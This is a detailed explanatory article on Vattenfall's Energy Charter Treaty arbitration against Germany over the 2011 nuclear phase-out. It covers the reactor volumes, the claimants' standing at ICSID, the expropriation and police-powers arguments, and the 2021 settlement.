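# Vattenfall's Energy Charter Treaty arbitration against Germany over the nuclear phase-out

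## What did Germany shut down, and what is an investment treaty claim?

Vattenfall v. Germany was an international arbitration over Germany's exit from nuclear power. In May 2012 Vattenfall, a utility owned by the Swedish state, claimed compensation from Germany because a 2011 law had closed its Krümmel and Brunsbüttel reactors on the river Elbe. It relied on the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), a 1994 agreement in which some fifty states promised to protect one another's energy investors. The case ended in a settlement in 2021. Germany paid about 2.4 billion euros to four utilities, including 1.425 billion to Vattenfall, and the arbitrators closed the case without ruling on whether Germany had broken the treaty.

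Vattenfall had asked for far more, 4.7 billion euros, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in the investment case register of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. In their closing order, ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the arbitrators wrote that the dispute was not over whether Germany should have nuclear power plants, but over whether owners should receive compensation when a state, after a democratic decision to end nuclear power, shuts their plants before the end of their economic life.

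### The three reactors

Krümmel was the most valuable of the plants. It was a boiling water reactor of about 1,400 megawatts at Geesthacht, upstream of Hamburg, and one of the largest of its type in the world. Vattenfall ran it and owned it equally with the German utility E.ON. Brunsbüttel, near the mouth of the Elbe, was older and had slightly more than half the capacity. Vattenfall owned two thirds of it and E.ON one third.

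Vattenfall also had a 20 per cent stake in a third reactor, Brokdorf, which E.ON ran. Many accounts of the case leave Brokdorf out, and UNCTAD lists only the other two reactors, but the tribunal's order names all three. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) reviewed the 2011 law after the utilities complained, and its *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016) puts E.ON's share of Brokdorf at 80 per cent. Brokdorf kept running until the end of 2021, so Vattenfall's complaint about it concerned a shortened operating life rather than an immediate closure.

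Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, by contrast, had produced almost no electricity for four years when the law closed them. On 28 June 2007 a short circuit set fire to a transformer at Krümmel. Vattenfall restarted the reactor in June 2009 after two years of repairs, but about two weeks later a very similar short circuit in a transformer shut it down permanently. The plant's manager resigned, and E.ON's chief executive sent Vattenfall an angry letter about safety procedures. Brunsbüttel had also been idle since 2007.

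### From unlimited licences to fixed closing dates

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, German reactor licences had no end date. The government that took office after the 1998 election wanted to phase out nuclear power and negotiated the terms with the utilities, partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation. They reached an agreement in June 2000, and parliament turned it into law in April 2002.

The 2002 law contained no closing dates. It gave each reactor an electricity volume, meaning an amount of power that the reactor could still generate from 1 January 2000 onwards. Once the reactor had produced that amount, its right to operate lapsed. The negotiators worked out the volumes like this:

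V = 1.055 × A × (32 − t)

Here A is the reactor's annual reference output, the average of its five best years between 1990 and 1999, and t is the number of years it had already run. The factor 1.055 added a margin of 5.5 per cent. The figure of 32 years came from the assumption that a reactor would by then have paid back its cost and earned its owners a reasonable profit. Krümmel had run for almost 16 years by the start of 2000 and received 158.22 terawatt-hours (TWh), which implies a reference output of about 9.2 TWh a year. One TWh is a thousand gigawatt-hours (GWh), or a million megawatt-hours (MWh).

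A new government elected in 2009 kept the nuclear phase-out but wanted to postpone it, calling nuclear power a "bridging technology". Parliament's 11th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, in force from 14 December 2010, allowed the reactors to generate another 1,804 TWh in total. This extended their operation by about twelve years on average, with eight years for reactors that had started up by 1980 and fourteen for newer ones. In return, the operators agreed in a January 2011 contract to pay part of the extra profit into a climate and energy fund.

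The extension lasted less than eight months. In mid-March 2011, days after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, the federal government and the state premiers ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors off the grid for a three-month safety review.

The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of nuclear specialists, then reported to the government that German plants had sturdier power supplies than Fukushima and that a comparable tsunami was practically impossible in Germany. An ethics commission nevertheless advised the government to leave nuclear power within a decade. It held that Fukushima had changed the perception of the risk but not the risk itself. Parliament followed that advice with the 13th Amendment, in force from 6 August 2011. The amendment cancelled the whole 2010 extension, restored the 2002 volumes and, for the first time, set a latest closing date for every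 reactor. Eight reactors, including Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, lost their right to generate electricity at the end of 6 August. The other nine had to close by staggered dates between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022.

| Reactor | Vattenfall's share | Commercial operation from | Volume under the 2002 law (TWh) | Extra volume granted in 2010 (TWh) | Latest closing date under the 13th Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
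| Brunsbüttel | two thirds | February 1977 | 47.67 | 41.04 | 6 August 2011 |
| Krümmel | 50% | March 1984 | 158.22 | 124.16 | 6 August 2011 |
| Brokdorf | 20% | December 1986 | 217.88 | 146.35 | 31 December 2021 |

### What the outages did to Krümmel's value

A reactor's volume shrinks only while it runs, so Krümmel's had barely changed since 2007. On 6 August 2011 it had 88,245 GWh left, more than half of what it had received in 2002. These figures come from the official English translation of the Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). The Court assumed that an average reactor generates 10,000 GWh a year, and at that rate Krümmel could have run for nearly nine more years. Brunsbüttel had about 11,000 GWh left. The utility RWE's Biblis A, which closed on the same day, had little more than 2,000. Krümmel accounted for two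 thirds of the unused volume at the eight closed plants.

Had Krümmel run normally from the middle of 2007, it would have used up very roughly 40,000 GWh of its generation allowance before the August 2011 law. On paper, its poor record therefore left Vattenfall with more to lose. The Constitutional Court rejected the argument that taxpayers should not have to compensate Vattenfall for volumes left unused because of its own mishaps. The judges reasoned that, before August 2011, the law limited how much an operator could generate but set no deadline. Operators could pace themselves and allow for technical downtime, and nothing suggested that Vattenfall had held back production to frustrate the phase-out.

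That answer settles who is to blame for the unused volumes, but not what they were worth. The Court observed that volumes have no value without a reactor in which to use them, so a buyer in early 2011 would have wanted to know whether Krümmel would restart. Vattenfall told the Court that it had planned to restart the reactor at the end of that year, and the judges had heard no substantiated safety objection to the plan. Still, Krümmel had generated electricity for only two weeks in four years, which made it harder to price than a plant on the grid.

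The outage probably also helped to put Krümmel among the immediate closures. Krümmel was not old by German standards, and Grafenrheinfeld, which had started up two years earlier, kept its licence until the end of 2015. But Krümmel was already off the grid in spring 2011, and the ethics commission argued that Germany was evidently managing without it and the seven oldest plants. The closure left Krümmel with an operating life of 27.4 years. No other reactor fell so far short of 32 years, and the Court found no adequate reason for the difference.

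### How a closed reactor could sell its volumes

Closing a reactor did not cancel its remaining 2002 volumes. The law had always let operators transfer volumes from one reactor to another, freely if the receiving reactor was younger, and the 13th Amendment extended this to volumes from reactors that had lost their right to operate.

In July 2019, 10,000 GWh, about a year of output, was transferred from Krümmel's account to that of Grohnde, a younger reactor run by E.ON's nuclear subsidiary PreussenElektra. The transfer appears in the settlement contract that Germany and the utilities signed in March 2021, which parliament printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Without such top-ups, a running reactor could exhaust its own volume and have to stop early. Grohnde still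 had to close by 31 December 2021, however much volume was bought for it. The contract fixed a price of 13.92 euros per MWh for a later batch of Krümmel's volumes. At that price, 10,000 GWh would cost 139.2 million euros.

Vattenfall could use little of its electricity volume itself, since its only remaining stake in a running reactor was a fifth of Brokdorf. According to estimates before the Constitutional Court, about 46,000 GWh would go unused within the Vattenfall group. Only E.ON and EnBW had reactors that could use more, and E.ON made up at least two thirds of the buying power. The judges concluded that these two buyers could largely dictate the price, so they did not consider selling to a competitor an entirely reasonable way for Vattenfall to recover its loss.

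E.ON held a half share of Krümmel. Its subsidiary and Vattenfall disagreed about what that share meant for the reactor's volumes, and therefore about what E.ON owed for power rights that it regarded as partly its own. The dispute went to court in Hamburg.

### Investment treaties and the Energy Charter Treaty

A foreign company that loses a plant to a new law can normally sue in the national courts under national law, just as a domestic company can. Vattenfall's German nuclear subsidiary and the company that operated Krümmel did this when they challenged the 13th Amendment in the Constitutional Court, as did E.ON and RWE.

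Foreign investors may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, an agreement in which states promise certain treatment to investors from the other states that signed it. States typically promise to pay for property they expropriate and not to treat investors arbitrarily. Vattenfall alleged five separate breaches. Investors are not parties to the treaty and need no contract with the host state. They can enforce the promises because each state agrees in advance, in a further clause, to arbitrate with them. Lawyers often describe this clause as a standing offer, which the investor accepts by filing a claim. In the resulting procedure, called investor-state arbitration, a panel of private individuals whom the parties help to choose decides the case instead of a national court.

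The panel applies the treaty, so it can reach a different result from a national court. A law can satisfy a country's constitution and still breach its treaty obligations, or the other way round. The remedies can also differ. The Constitutional Court ordered parliament to amend the 13th Amendment, while Vattenfall sought money from the arbitrators.

The ECT has dozens of parties, while many investment treaties have only two, and it covers only the energy sector. It came out of the end of the Cold War. The preamble to the *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994) refers to the Charter of Paris of 1990, in which the former blocs declared their division over, and to a political declaration on energy signed at The Hague in 1991. According to the Final Act, which accompanies the text in the European Energy Charter Conference's *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994), the negotiators wanted to encourage industrial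 co-operation between East and West by giving legal safeguards to investment, transit and trade. Western companies had capital and technology, and the former Soviet bloc had oil, gas and ageing power stations, but investors were wary of putting money into countries whose laws were changing fast.

By June 1995, 49 countries and the European Communities had signed the Energy Charter Treaty, according to the energy lawyer Wälde in *Investment Arbitration Under the Energy Charter Treaty*. It came into force in April 1998. Part III contains the promises to investors, and Part V contains the rules for disputes. The promises bind western and eastern members alike, so a Swedish utility could use a treaty meant for East-West investment in a dispute with Germany.

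### From a request to three arbitrators

Vattenfall took its claim to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington. ICSID registers claims, keeps a list of possible arbitrators, and supplies the secretariat and hearing rooms, but a tribunal decides each case. It operates under a convention that the World Bank's Executive Directors approved in the 1960s. According to ICSID's introductory guide, a tribunal's award binds both sides, and every member state must recognise and enforce it. This is the main attraction for investors. ICSID had few cases in its early years but had registered 1,085 by the end of 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

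Many treaties require an investor to wait before filing, usually for three to six months, so that the two sides can try to negotiate. The investor then sends ICSID a request for arbitration. The Secretary-General registers the request unless the dispute is manifestly outside the Centre's jurisdiction, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Overview of Procedure in ICSID Arbitration*. Registration therefore doesn't mean that a claim has merit, and the tribunal can still decide that it has no power to hear the case. ICSID received Vattenfall's request on 14 May 2012 and registered it on 31 May, slightly faster than the three-week average given in ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*.

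To form the three-member tribunal, Vattenfall chose Daniel Price, an American, and Germany chose Vaughan Lowe, a British professor. ICSID held two ballots to choose the third arbitrator, who presides, but neither produced a candidate both sides accepted. It was about to make the appointment itself when the parties agreed on Albert Jan van den Berg, a Dutch professor, in December 2012. Germany then pressed Price about the disclosures that arbitrators must make when they accept a case. Price resigned in January 2013, saying he wished to avoid delay, and the proceeding stopped until Vattenfall replaced him with Charles Brower, another American, in late February.

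More than nine months passed between the request for arbitration and the settling of the tribunal's membership. Germany denied breaching the treaty and disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction over both the claimants and the subject matter. Of the five claimants, only the parent company, Vattenfall AB, was Swedish; the other four were German.

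## How could a company owned by the Swedish state sue Germany?

The 13th Amendment restricted the reactors of four utilities, but only Vattenfall could take Germany to an international tribunal. The ECT's standing offer to arbitrate covers only disputes between a member state and an investor from another member state. E.ON, RWE and EnBW were German companies, so they could sue only in the German courts. Vattenfall sued both there and before an international tribunal.

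The treaty defines investors broadly. Under Article 1(7), any company or other organisation set up under the law of a member state qualifies, as does any citizen or permanent resident. The organisation can be any size, and its owners need not be private. Under Article 1(6), an investment is any kind of asset that an investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly. The article's examples include physical property, companies, shares, claims to money, and rights under a law, contract or licence to do business in the energy sector. Vattenfall AB was an investor of Sweden because it was a Swedish company. Its stakes in the German reactors were investments, even though it held them through a chain of German subsidiaries.

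A claimant at ICSID must also meet the conditions in Article 25 of the ICSID Convention. The case must be a legal dispute that arises directly out of an investment, between a state that has joined the Convention and a "national of another Contracting State", and both sides must have consented in writing. A company must already have its foreign nationality on the date of consent, so it can't acquire one later in order to sue.

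Vattenfall pursued a constitutional complaint and arbitration at the same time. It filed the complaint in February 2012, three months before it requested arbitration. Some ECT members, listed in an annex to the treaty, refuse to arbitrate a dispute that the investor has already taken to their national courts. The list includes Sweden but not Germany, so a German utility with the same grievance against Sweden would have had to choose between the two routes.

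### The Swedish state as owner

The ECT's definition of an investor does not exclude state-owned companies. The ICSID Convention is less clear. Its drafters wanted to encourage private investment across borders, and its preamble refers to private international investment. If a company is merely an arm of its government, its claim looks like a dispute between two states, which ICSID has no power to hear.

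The usual answer comes from Aron Broches, the World Bank general counsel who led the drafting of the ICSID Convention. He proposed that a government-owned company should count as a "national of another Contracting State" unless it is acting as the government's agent or carrying out an essentially governmental function. Under this test, state ownership alone does not disqualify a company.

Vattenfall had a strong case that its function was commercial, since it generated electricity for sale and E.ON, a private company, was its partner in the same reactors. To show that Vattenfall was an agent of the Swedish government, Germany would have needed evidence that the government had directed the investment. The arbitrators do not seem to have been much troubled by Vattenfall's state ownership. None of the eight questions about jurisdiction and damages that they put to the parties in 2018 concerned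 it.

The test is harder to apply when a government has political reasons for a commercial act. A state might tell its utility to buy a foreign power station to secure the country's supply. The utility would still be buying an asset and selling electricity, but the state would have made the decision.

Germany is now making an argument of this kind in another case. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a Swiss state-owned utility, invested in a large modern coal plant in Germany and is claiming under the ECT over the German coal exit (Nacimiento, Gayer and colleagues, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, 2025). In its pleading of May 2026, Germany raises an objection headed "State control over the decision to invest" (reproduced in part in OGEL's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany*, 2026). The objection relies on Article 25 and on a rule of state responsibility that treats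 a company's conduct as the state's own if the state directed or controlled it. Germany also argues that AET needed approval for the investment under the law that governs it.

That approach would allow fewer state-owned investors to bring claims than a test of function alone. A company could run an ordinary power station and still lose its claim because a public body had decided on the purchase. AET maintains that it is a national of another contracting state. Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany* still listed the case as pending in June 2026.

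### Four German claimants

The harder problem for Vattenfall was that four of its five claimants were German. They formed a chain:

| Claimant | Nationality | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall AB | Swedish | Swedish state |
| Vattenfall GmbH | German | Vattenfall AB |
| Vattenfall Europe Nuclear Energy GmbH | German | Vattenfall GmbH |
| Brunsbüttel operating partnership | German | Vattenfall's nuclear subsidiary (two thirds), E.ON (one third) |
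| Krümmel operating partnership | German | Vattenfall's nuclear subsidiary (half), E.ON (half) |

According to ICSID (2011), Vattenfall had brought an earlier claim over a coal-fired plant in Hamburg in the same way, with one Swedish and two German claimants.

Normally a German company cannot sue Germany at ICSID. Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention makes an exception when the parties agree to treat a local company as foreign because foreigners control it. Article 26(7) of the ECT supplies that agreement in advance for a company that has the nationality of the state it is suing, provided that investors of another ECT member controlled it before the dispute arose.

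The exception exists because many countries require foreign investors to work through a local company. Shiralkar (2021) explains in *Vattenfall Dispute Settled* that the exception lets a state keep that requirement without the foreign owner losing its treaty protection.

Krümmel did not fit the rule well. Shiralkar describes Vattenfall AB as the majority shareholder in all four German claimants, but the group owned exactly half of Krümmel. Whether half is enough depends on the meaning of control. Under an understanding in the ECT's Final Act, written for the definition of investment, control means control in fact, judged by factors including the investor's financial interest and its influence over management and the choice of board members. Vattenfall ran the plant, which counted in its favour. But an equal partner can usually block important decisions, so E.ON presumably had considerable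 influence too.

Even if Vattenfall controlled Krümmel, the tribunal still had to decide how much of the loss the partnership could claim. Vattenfall wanted the two operating partnerships to recover their losses in full. Germany replied that Article 26(7) gave them only "procedural standing", meaning that they could appear as claimants but could recover no more than their foreign parent's share of the damage. Otherwise, Germany argued, Vattenfall would be bringing E.ON's claim as well as its own.

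Krümmel and Brunsbüttel together had unused volumes of about 99,000 GWh. Half of Krümmel's volume plus two thirds of Brunsbüttel's is only about 51,500 GWh. By this rough measure, Germany's reading would have cut the claim for the two reactors almost in half.

At the October 2016 hearing, the presiding arbitrator pressed Vattenfall on why damages should be treated differently from dividends, since someone with half the shares in a company normally gets half the dividends. Vattenfall's lawyer answered that the treaty treats a local company under foreign control as an investor in its own right, which can claim for all the damage it has suffered. Another arbitrator asked whether, on that approach, E.ON could claim for the whole of the Brokdorf plant because it controlled it. Vattenfall was claiming only for its own 20 per cent of Brokdorf.

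The treaty's wording does not settle whether Vattenfall's German companies could bring claims themselves. The treaty allows arbitration only with an investor of another member state, and a company set up in Germany is an investor of Germany. Article 26(7) calls the local company an "Investor", which seems to help Vattenfall, but the treaty's definition of that term covers any company set up in a member state. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Recommendation on Disqualification Proposal* (2020) points out that Article 26(7) changes the local company's status for the purposes of the ICSID Convention, and that nothing in the ECT directly addresses its status under the treaty itself.

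Shiralkar thinks Germany's reading leads to an absurd result, since a company could be a claimant without any rights of its own to enforce. A foreign parent can already claim for damage to its shares, so a rule that gave the subsidiary nothing more would serve little purpose. The argument has some force, but it is weaker for Krümmel than for a wholly owned subsidiary. The ECT's purpose is to protect foreign investment, and half of Krümmel was an investment by E.ON, a German company, in its own country. Full damages would have gone to a partnership that E.ON half owned.

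The choice of ICSID also mattered for local subsidiaries. In *PV Investors v. Spain*, a solar case under different arbitration rules, most of the tribunal held that Spanish subsidiaries could not claim, because Article 26(7) covered only proceedings under the ICSID Convention and ICSID's related rules. Charles Brower, who also sat in the Vattenfall case, dissented.

If the tribunal had excluded the German subsidiaries, Vattenfall, the Swedish parent, could still have claimed for the lost value of what it owned through them. It prepared alternative damages figures for that possibility. The dispute over the subsidiaries was therefore mainly about the size of any award.

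### What the tribunal was still asking in 2018

Germany wanted the tribunal to rule on jurisdiction before considering the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in September 2014 and heard everything together two years later. In August 2018 it rejected the argument that an investor from one EU state cannot bring such a claim against another EU state. It left open Germany's other objections, which concerned both the claimants and the subject matter of the dispute. For example, Germany argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over Vattenfall's claims about a tax on nuclear fuel.

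On 26 October 2018, more than six years after the request for arbitration, the tribunal told the parties that they had not sufficiently addressed its jurisdiction over the third, fourth and fifth claimants, which were the nuclear subsidiary and the two operating partnerships. *Recommendation Pursuant to the Request by ICSID Dated 24 January 2019* (Siblesz, 2019) contains the full text of the tribunal's questions.

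The arbitrators wanted to know what "foreign" meant in "foreign control". Vattenfall GmbH had a Swedish parent, but the next company down was a German subsidiary of Vattenfall GmbH, which was itself German. The arbitrators asked whether such a subsidiary also counted as under foreign control, or whether the lower companies were part of the investment that Vattenfall had made through Vattenfall GmbH. If they were part of the investment, they might be assets in the dispute rather than claimants.

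They also asked how Vattenfall's chain of ownership compared with the one in a 1980s case against Senegal, where the tribunal had looked past a Panamanian shareholder to the Belgians who controlled it. That precedent favoured looking past intermediate companies, but the intermediate company in the Senegal case was foreign, while Vattenfall's was German.

Germany asked for the arbitrators to be removed, partly because of these questions. Hugo Siblesz, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, reviewed the request and found it "hardly surprising" that the arbitrators wanted more argument, since no earlier tribunal appeared to have examined the point. The arbitration ended before the arbitrators decided the point.

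### Vattenfall's standing in the Constitutional Court

State ownership caused more difficulty in Germany's own courts. Article 14 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, protects property, but German public bodies and the companies they own cannot normally rely on it. Fundamental rights protect people against the state, so a state that claimed them would be holding rights against itself.

In 2009 a chamber of the Constitutional Court left open whether this bar applied to Vattenfall, and the question was still unanswered when the company went to ICSID. pv magazine (2016), citing the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, gave this uncertainty as a reason for the second claim.

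The Court let the complaint proceed in its 2016 judgment, for three reasons that Minnemann (2021) sets out in *Vattenfall v. Federal Republic of Germany*. Sweden is not bound by the Basic Law, so a Swedish state company that invokes rights under it is not claiming them against itself. The company has no public power in Germany, so its complaint cannot weaken the protection of German citizens. And without a constitutional complaint, it would have had no legal protection in Germany against the statute. The Court limited this reasoning to the special circumstances of the case. According to Minnemann, it was the first time the Court had accepted such a complaint from a company wholly owned by an EU member state.

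Oddly, EnBW, the other publicly owned utility, had fewer legal options than Swedish state-owned Vattenfall, even though nearly all of its shares belong to the German state of Baden-Württemberg and to local authorities there. EnBW did not join the other utilities' constitutional complaints and could use only the ordinary courts, while Vattenfall had both a constitutional complaint and a treaty claim.

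### Should foreign owners have a second forum?

Germany's Constitutional Court heard Vattenfall's complaint and ruled against the government in December 2016, finding a breach of the company's property rights. The arbitration tribunal never ruled on the merits. In Germany's case, this weakens the usual argument for investment arbitration, which is that foreigners need a neutral forum because they have no vote in the host country and may face biased courts.

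Vattenfall's better argument in 2012 was that it could not rely on the German remedy, because it did not know whether the Court would hear its case and the Court would not award damages. Vattenfall also said it could not wait several years for the Court before going to ICSID, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Battle on Two Fronts*. The delay continued after the Court ruled, and at a hearing in November 2020 Vattenfall's side told the arbitrators that Germany had still not compensated it.

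Vattenfall also thought Germany should reciprocate Sweden's treatment of German investors. 4C Offshore's *Vatenfall takes Germany to court over Nuclear* reports that Sweden compensated the German owners of its Barsebäck nuclear plant when it decided in 1997 to close it. This precedent supports paying owners who lose a plant early, whatever their nationality, but it doesn't explain why only foreign owners should be able to go to a tribunal.

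Campaigners object to that difference. Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe (2026), in *ISDS vs. the Climate*, call investor-state arbitration an exclusive privilege for corporations. TNI (2013), a research and campaign group, criticised the ECT for letting foreign investors bypass domestic courts. But Vattenfall used the German courts alongside the tribunal, so the stronger complaint is that it had a second chance that its German competitors lacked.

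State ownership makes that advantage harder to justify. Without a treaty, a private investor would have to persuade its own government to take up its case, which the government might refuse to do for diplomatic reasons. The Swedish state owned Vattenfall and could raise the matter with Germany directly. The ECT also has a separate arbitration procedure for disputes between states.

Krümmel is the clearest example of the unequal treatment, since the same law closed the reactor for both owners, E.ON and Vattenfall, on the same day. Both could ask German judges to review the law, but only Vattenfall could also ask three arbitrators for damages, possibly including damages for E.ON's half.

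## Which treaty promises did Vattenfall say Germany had broken?

Vattenfall accused Germany of breaking the ECT in five ways. One claim rested on Article 13, which restricts expropriation. The other four rested on Article 10(1), which contains several promises about how a state will treat foreign investments. The table lists the claims in the same order as the arbitrators' closing order, published by ICSID. The quoted words come from the treaty text on UNCTAD's website.

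| Claim | Treaty promise | What tribunals usually ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful expropriation | Article 13(1): no expropriation or measure "having effect equivalent" to it, except on four conditions | How much value or use did the owner lose, and for how long? |
| Breach of obligations | Article 10(1): the state shall observe "any obligations it has entered into" with an investor or investment | Did the state commit itself to this investor, or only pass a general law? |
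| Unfair treatment | Article 10(1): "fair and equitable treatment" at all times | Did the state act arbitrarily, or defeat expectations it had created? |
| Unreasonable or discriminatory measures | Article 10(1): no such measure may "in any way impair" the use or enjoyment of an investment | Does the measure serve a rational aim, and does it treat like cases alike? |
| Lack of protection | Article 10(1): "the most constant protection and security" | Did the state take proper care to protect the investment from harm? |

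Most of the pleadings are not public, including Vattenfall's main memorial of September 2013 and Germany's answer of August 2014. The closing order lists the claims but not the arguments. Video of the first and last days of the October 2016 hearing stayed online, and an artist's script hosted by DDA Genève, which is not an official transcript, contains passages that appear to come from the hearing. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out Put to the Test in International Investment Arbitration?* (Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, 2013) predicted four of the five claims from the treaty and earlier awards. Apart from what the lawyers said on camera, any account of how Vattenfall argued its claims is therefore largely a reconstruction.

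### Expropriation

Article 13(1) allows a state to expropriate a foreign investment only if it acts in the public interest, does not discriminate, follows due process of law and pays prompt, adequate and effective compensation. Wolters Kluwer points out that the 13th Amendment offered the owners no compensation. So if closing the reactors amounted to expropriation, it was unlawful, however good Germany's reasons were. Germany's best defence was that the closures were not an expropriation.

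Germany never took ownership of the reactors, so Vattenfall had to show indirect expropriation, meaning a measure that leaves the owner with title but takes away most of the property's value or use. According to Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, tribunals have tested for this in different ways. Some look mainly at how severe and lasting the effect is, and give little weight to the state's purpose. Others weigh the owner's burden against the public benefit and ask whether the measure was necessary. A few have held that general regulation in the public interest is not expropriation, whatever its effect. Article 13 doesn't specify which approach is right.

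If the tribunal had looked only at the effect of the phase-out, Vattenfall would have had a strong claim for Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. Parliament had permanently closed both reactors by name, leaving Vattenfall mostly with the cost of dismantling them. The claim for Brokdorf was much weaker because that reactor ran for another decade, and Vattenfall's loss there was its share of the extra electricity volume granted in 2010.

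The 2010 extension had given the two closed reactors about 165 TWh of extra volume between them, on top of the roughly 99 TWh they had left from 2002. More than 60 per cent of the generation they lost therefore depended on a right less than eight months old. The treaty's definition of an investment includes rights under a law or licence, which helped Vattenfall, but a tribunal could easily have treated a new statutory allowance as less secure than the volumes the utilities had negotiated in 2000.

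Germany's lawyer, Sabine Konrad, also argued in her closing statement that the tribunal should measure the loss against Vattenfall's whole German electricity business, which included lignite and hard coal plants. Customers don't care which plant their electricity comes from, so in her view there was one product, one market and one business. She added that a rule affecting nuclear plants has repercussions for the others through the merit order, which ranks power stations by running cost and determines which run and at what price. Closing cheap nuclear plants would presumably have raised the price that Vattenfall's coal plants earned.

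Whether that argument worked depended on which company was claiming. Each of the two operating partnerships existed to run one reactor, so the law ended its business. For the Swedish parent, the closures were a large loss, but only to one part of a much larger group. The tribunal's doubts about whether the partnerships could be claimants therefore affected both the expropriation claim itself and the amount of damages.

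Article 13 also requires a state to pay the investment's fair market value immediately before the expropriation, or news that it was coming, affected the price. Vattenfall's expert valued the reactors as of 14 March 2011, when the government announced its first response to Fukushima. In 2018, according to Siblesz, the tribunal asked both sides for valuations as of 29 June 2011, the day before parliament adopted the 13th Amendment. By that date, Brunsbüttel had been under the government's shutdown order for more than three months, and any buyer would have expected a closure law.

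### The police powers defence

Germany very probably also argued that the closures were an exercise of its police powers. Vattenfall's lawyer Kaj Hobér devoted part of his closing statement to "the right to regulate", and Germany later used the same defence in the AET case over its coal exit.

The argument starts from every state's power to regulate for health, safety and public welfare. A state keeps that power when it signs an investment treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise, and investors buy property subject to that power. When the state uses it in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim, it takes nothing the investor had a right to keep. The measure is therefore not an expropriation, and the state owes no compensation under Article 13, however large the loss.

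Most people accept that states may regulate, but they disagree about whether an owner can lose everything without compensation. The two leading cases do not really test that question.

In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tobacco company challenged rules that made health warnings cover 80 per cent of cigarette packets and limited each brand to a single variant. The tribunal issued its decision (ICSID, *Award*, 2016) three months before the Vattenfall hearing. According to the American Society of International Law, the tribunal held that Uruguay had validly used its police powers because it had acted in good faith to protect public welfare and the rules were non-discriminatory and proportionate. Australian Outlook reports that the tribunal also noted a trend since 2000 towards separating police powers from indirect expropriation.

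But Philip Morris still had a business in Uruguay. The tribunal found that the rules had not deprived the company of enough value to count as expropriation, and that finding was sufficient to defeat the claim. A Harvard Law Review case note, *Private International Law Recent International Decision*, observes that the ruling on police powers was not necessary to the decision.

*Chemtura v. Canada* has the same limitation. An American chemicals company claimed 100 million dollars after Canada banned the pesticide lindane over its effects on health and the environment. Both sides agreed that the investment was the company's whole Canadian subsidiary, and lindane products were only a small part of its sales. The tribunal therefore found no substantial deprivation. It added that the ban was a valid exercise of police powers, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. The panel included Charles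 Brower, who later sat in the Vattenfall case, as UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada* shows. James Crawford sat on both the Chemtura and Philip Morris tribunals, so the two awards are not entirely independent authorities.

At Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, by contrast, the tribunal might have had to decide whether police powers excuse a nearly total loss. The Philip Morris award could have helped Germany somewhat. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* says the tribunal required only a reasonable, good-faith attempt to address a public health concern, without proof that the measure had caused any improvement. Under that standard, Germany would have had to prove only that parliament was honestly trying to remove a danger, not that its reactors had become more dangerous.

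The other conditions were harder for Germany to meet. Krümmel lost far more of its expected operating life than comparable reactors, which weakened any claim that Germany had been even-handed. No treaty required Germany to close its reactors, whereas Uruguay could point to international obligations on tobacco control. Proportionality was difficult to show because the government's own safety panel had just reported favourably on the plants, although a legislature may reasonably want more protection than its engineers think necessary.

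The case against the defence rests mainly on the wording of Article 13, which lists both public interest and compensation as conditions of a lawful expropriation. The negotiators evidently expected states to pay even when they expropriated for good reasons. If a good reason meant that there was no expropriation, the compensation rule would cover little. The best-known award on this side is *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), in which the state had taken land for a nature reserve. The tribunal held that an environmental purpose, however laudable, did not remove the duty to pay. However, Costa Rica had expropriated the land directly, so the tribunal did not have to decide where regulation ends and expropriation begins.

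The Philip Morris tribunal decided that the public-interest condition in the treaty it was applying did not rule out police powers. Ranjan (2018), in *Police Powers, Indirect Expropriation in International Investment Law, and Article 31(3)(c)*, criticises its reasoning. Article 31(3)(c) lets a tribunal read a treaty in the light of other international law, so a tribunal can find police powers in a treaty that never mentions them, as happened in Philip Morris.

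Germany has since lost an ECT case over offshore wind power. In late 2024, the tribunal in *Strabag v. Germany* found that changes to German energy law had breached fair and equitable treatment and amounted to expropriation. Nacimiento and colleagues describe the award as the first against Germany. Tambe (2024), in *Investor State Dispute Settlement and Net Zero Initiatives*, concludes that a tribunal could find indirect expropriation even in the German coal exit, which, unlike the 13th Amendment, let plant owners bid for closure payments in reverse auctions.

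### The treaty's health exception

Germany couldn't use the ECT's exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", even though it seems to fit a nuclear closure. Under Article 24(2), that exception does not apply to Part III, which contains every promise that Vattenfall relied on. Article 24(1) separately excludes the rule on expropriation, Article 13, from all the exceptions in Article 24. A different exception, for essential security and public order, applies to Article 10 but not to Article 13.

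This drafting also gave Vattenfall a good argument against a police powers defence. The negotiators had written an exception for health measures and deliberately left investments out of it, so a tribunal that accepted a general public-health defence would be allowing an exception they had chosen not to grant.

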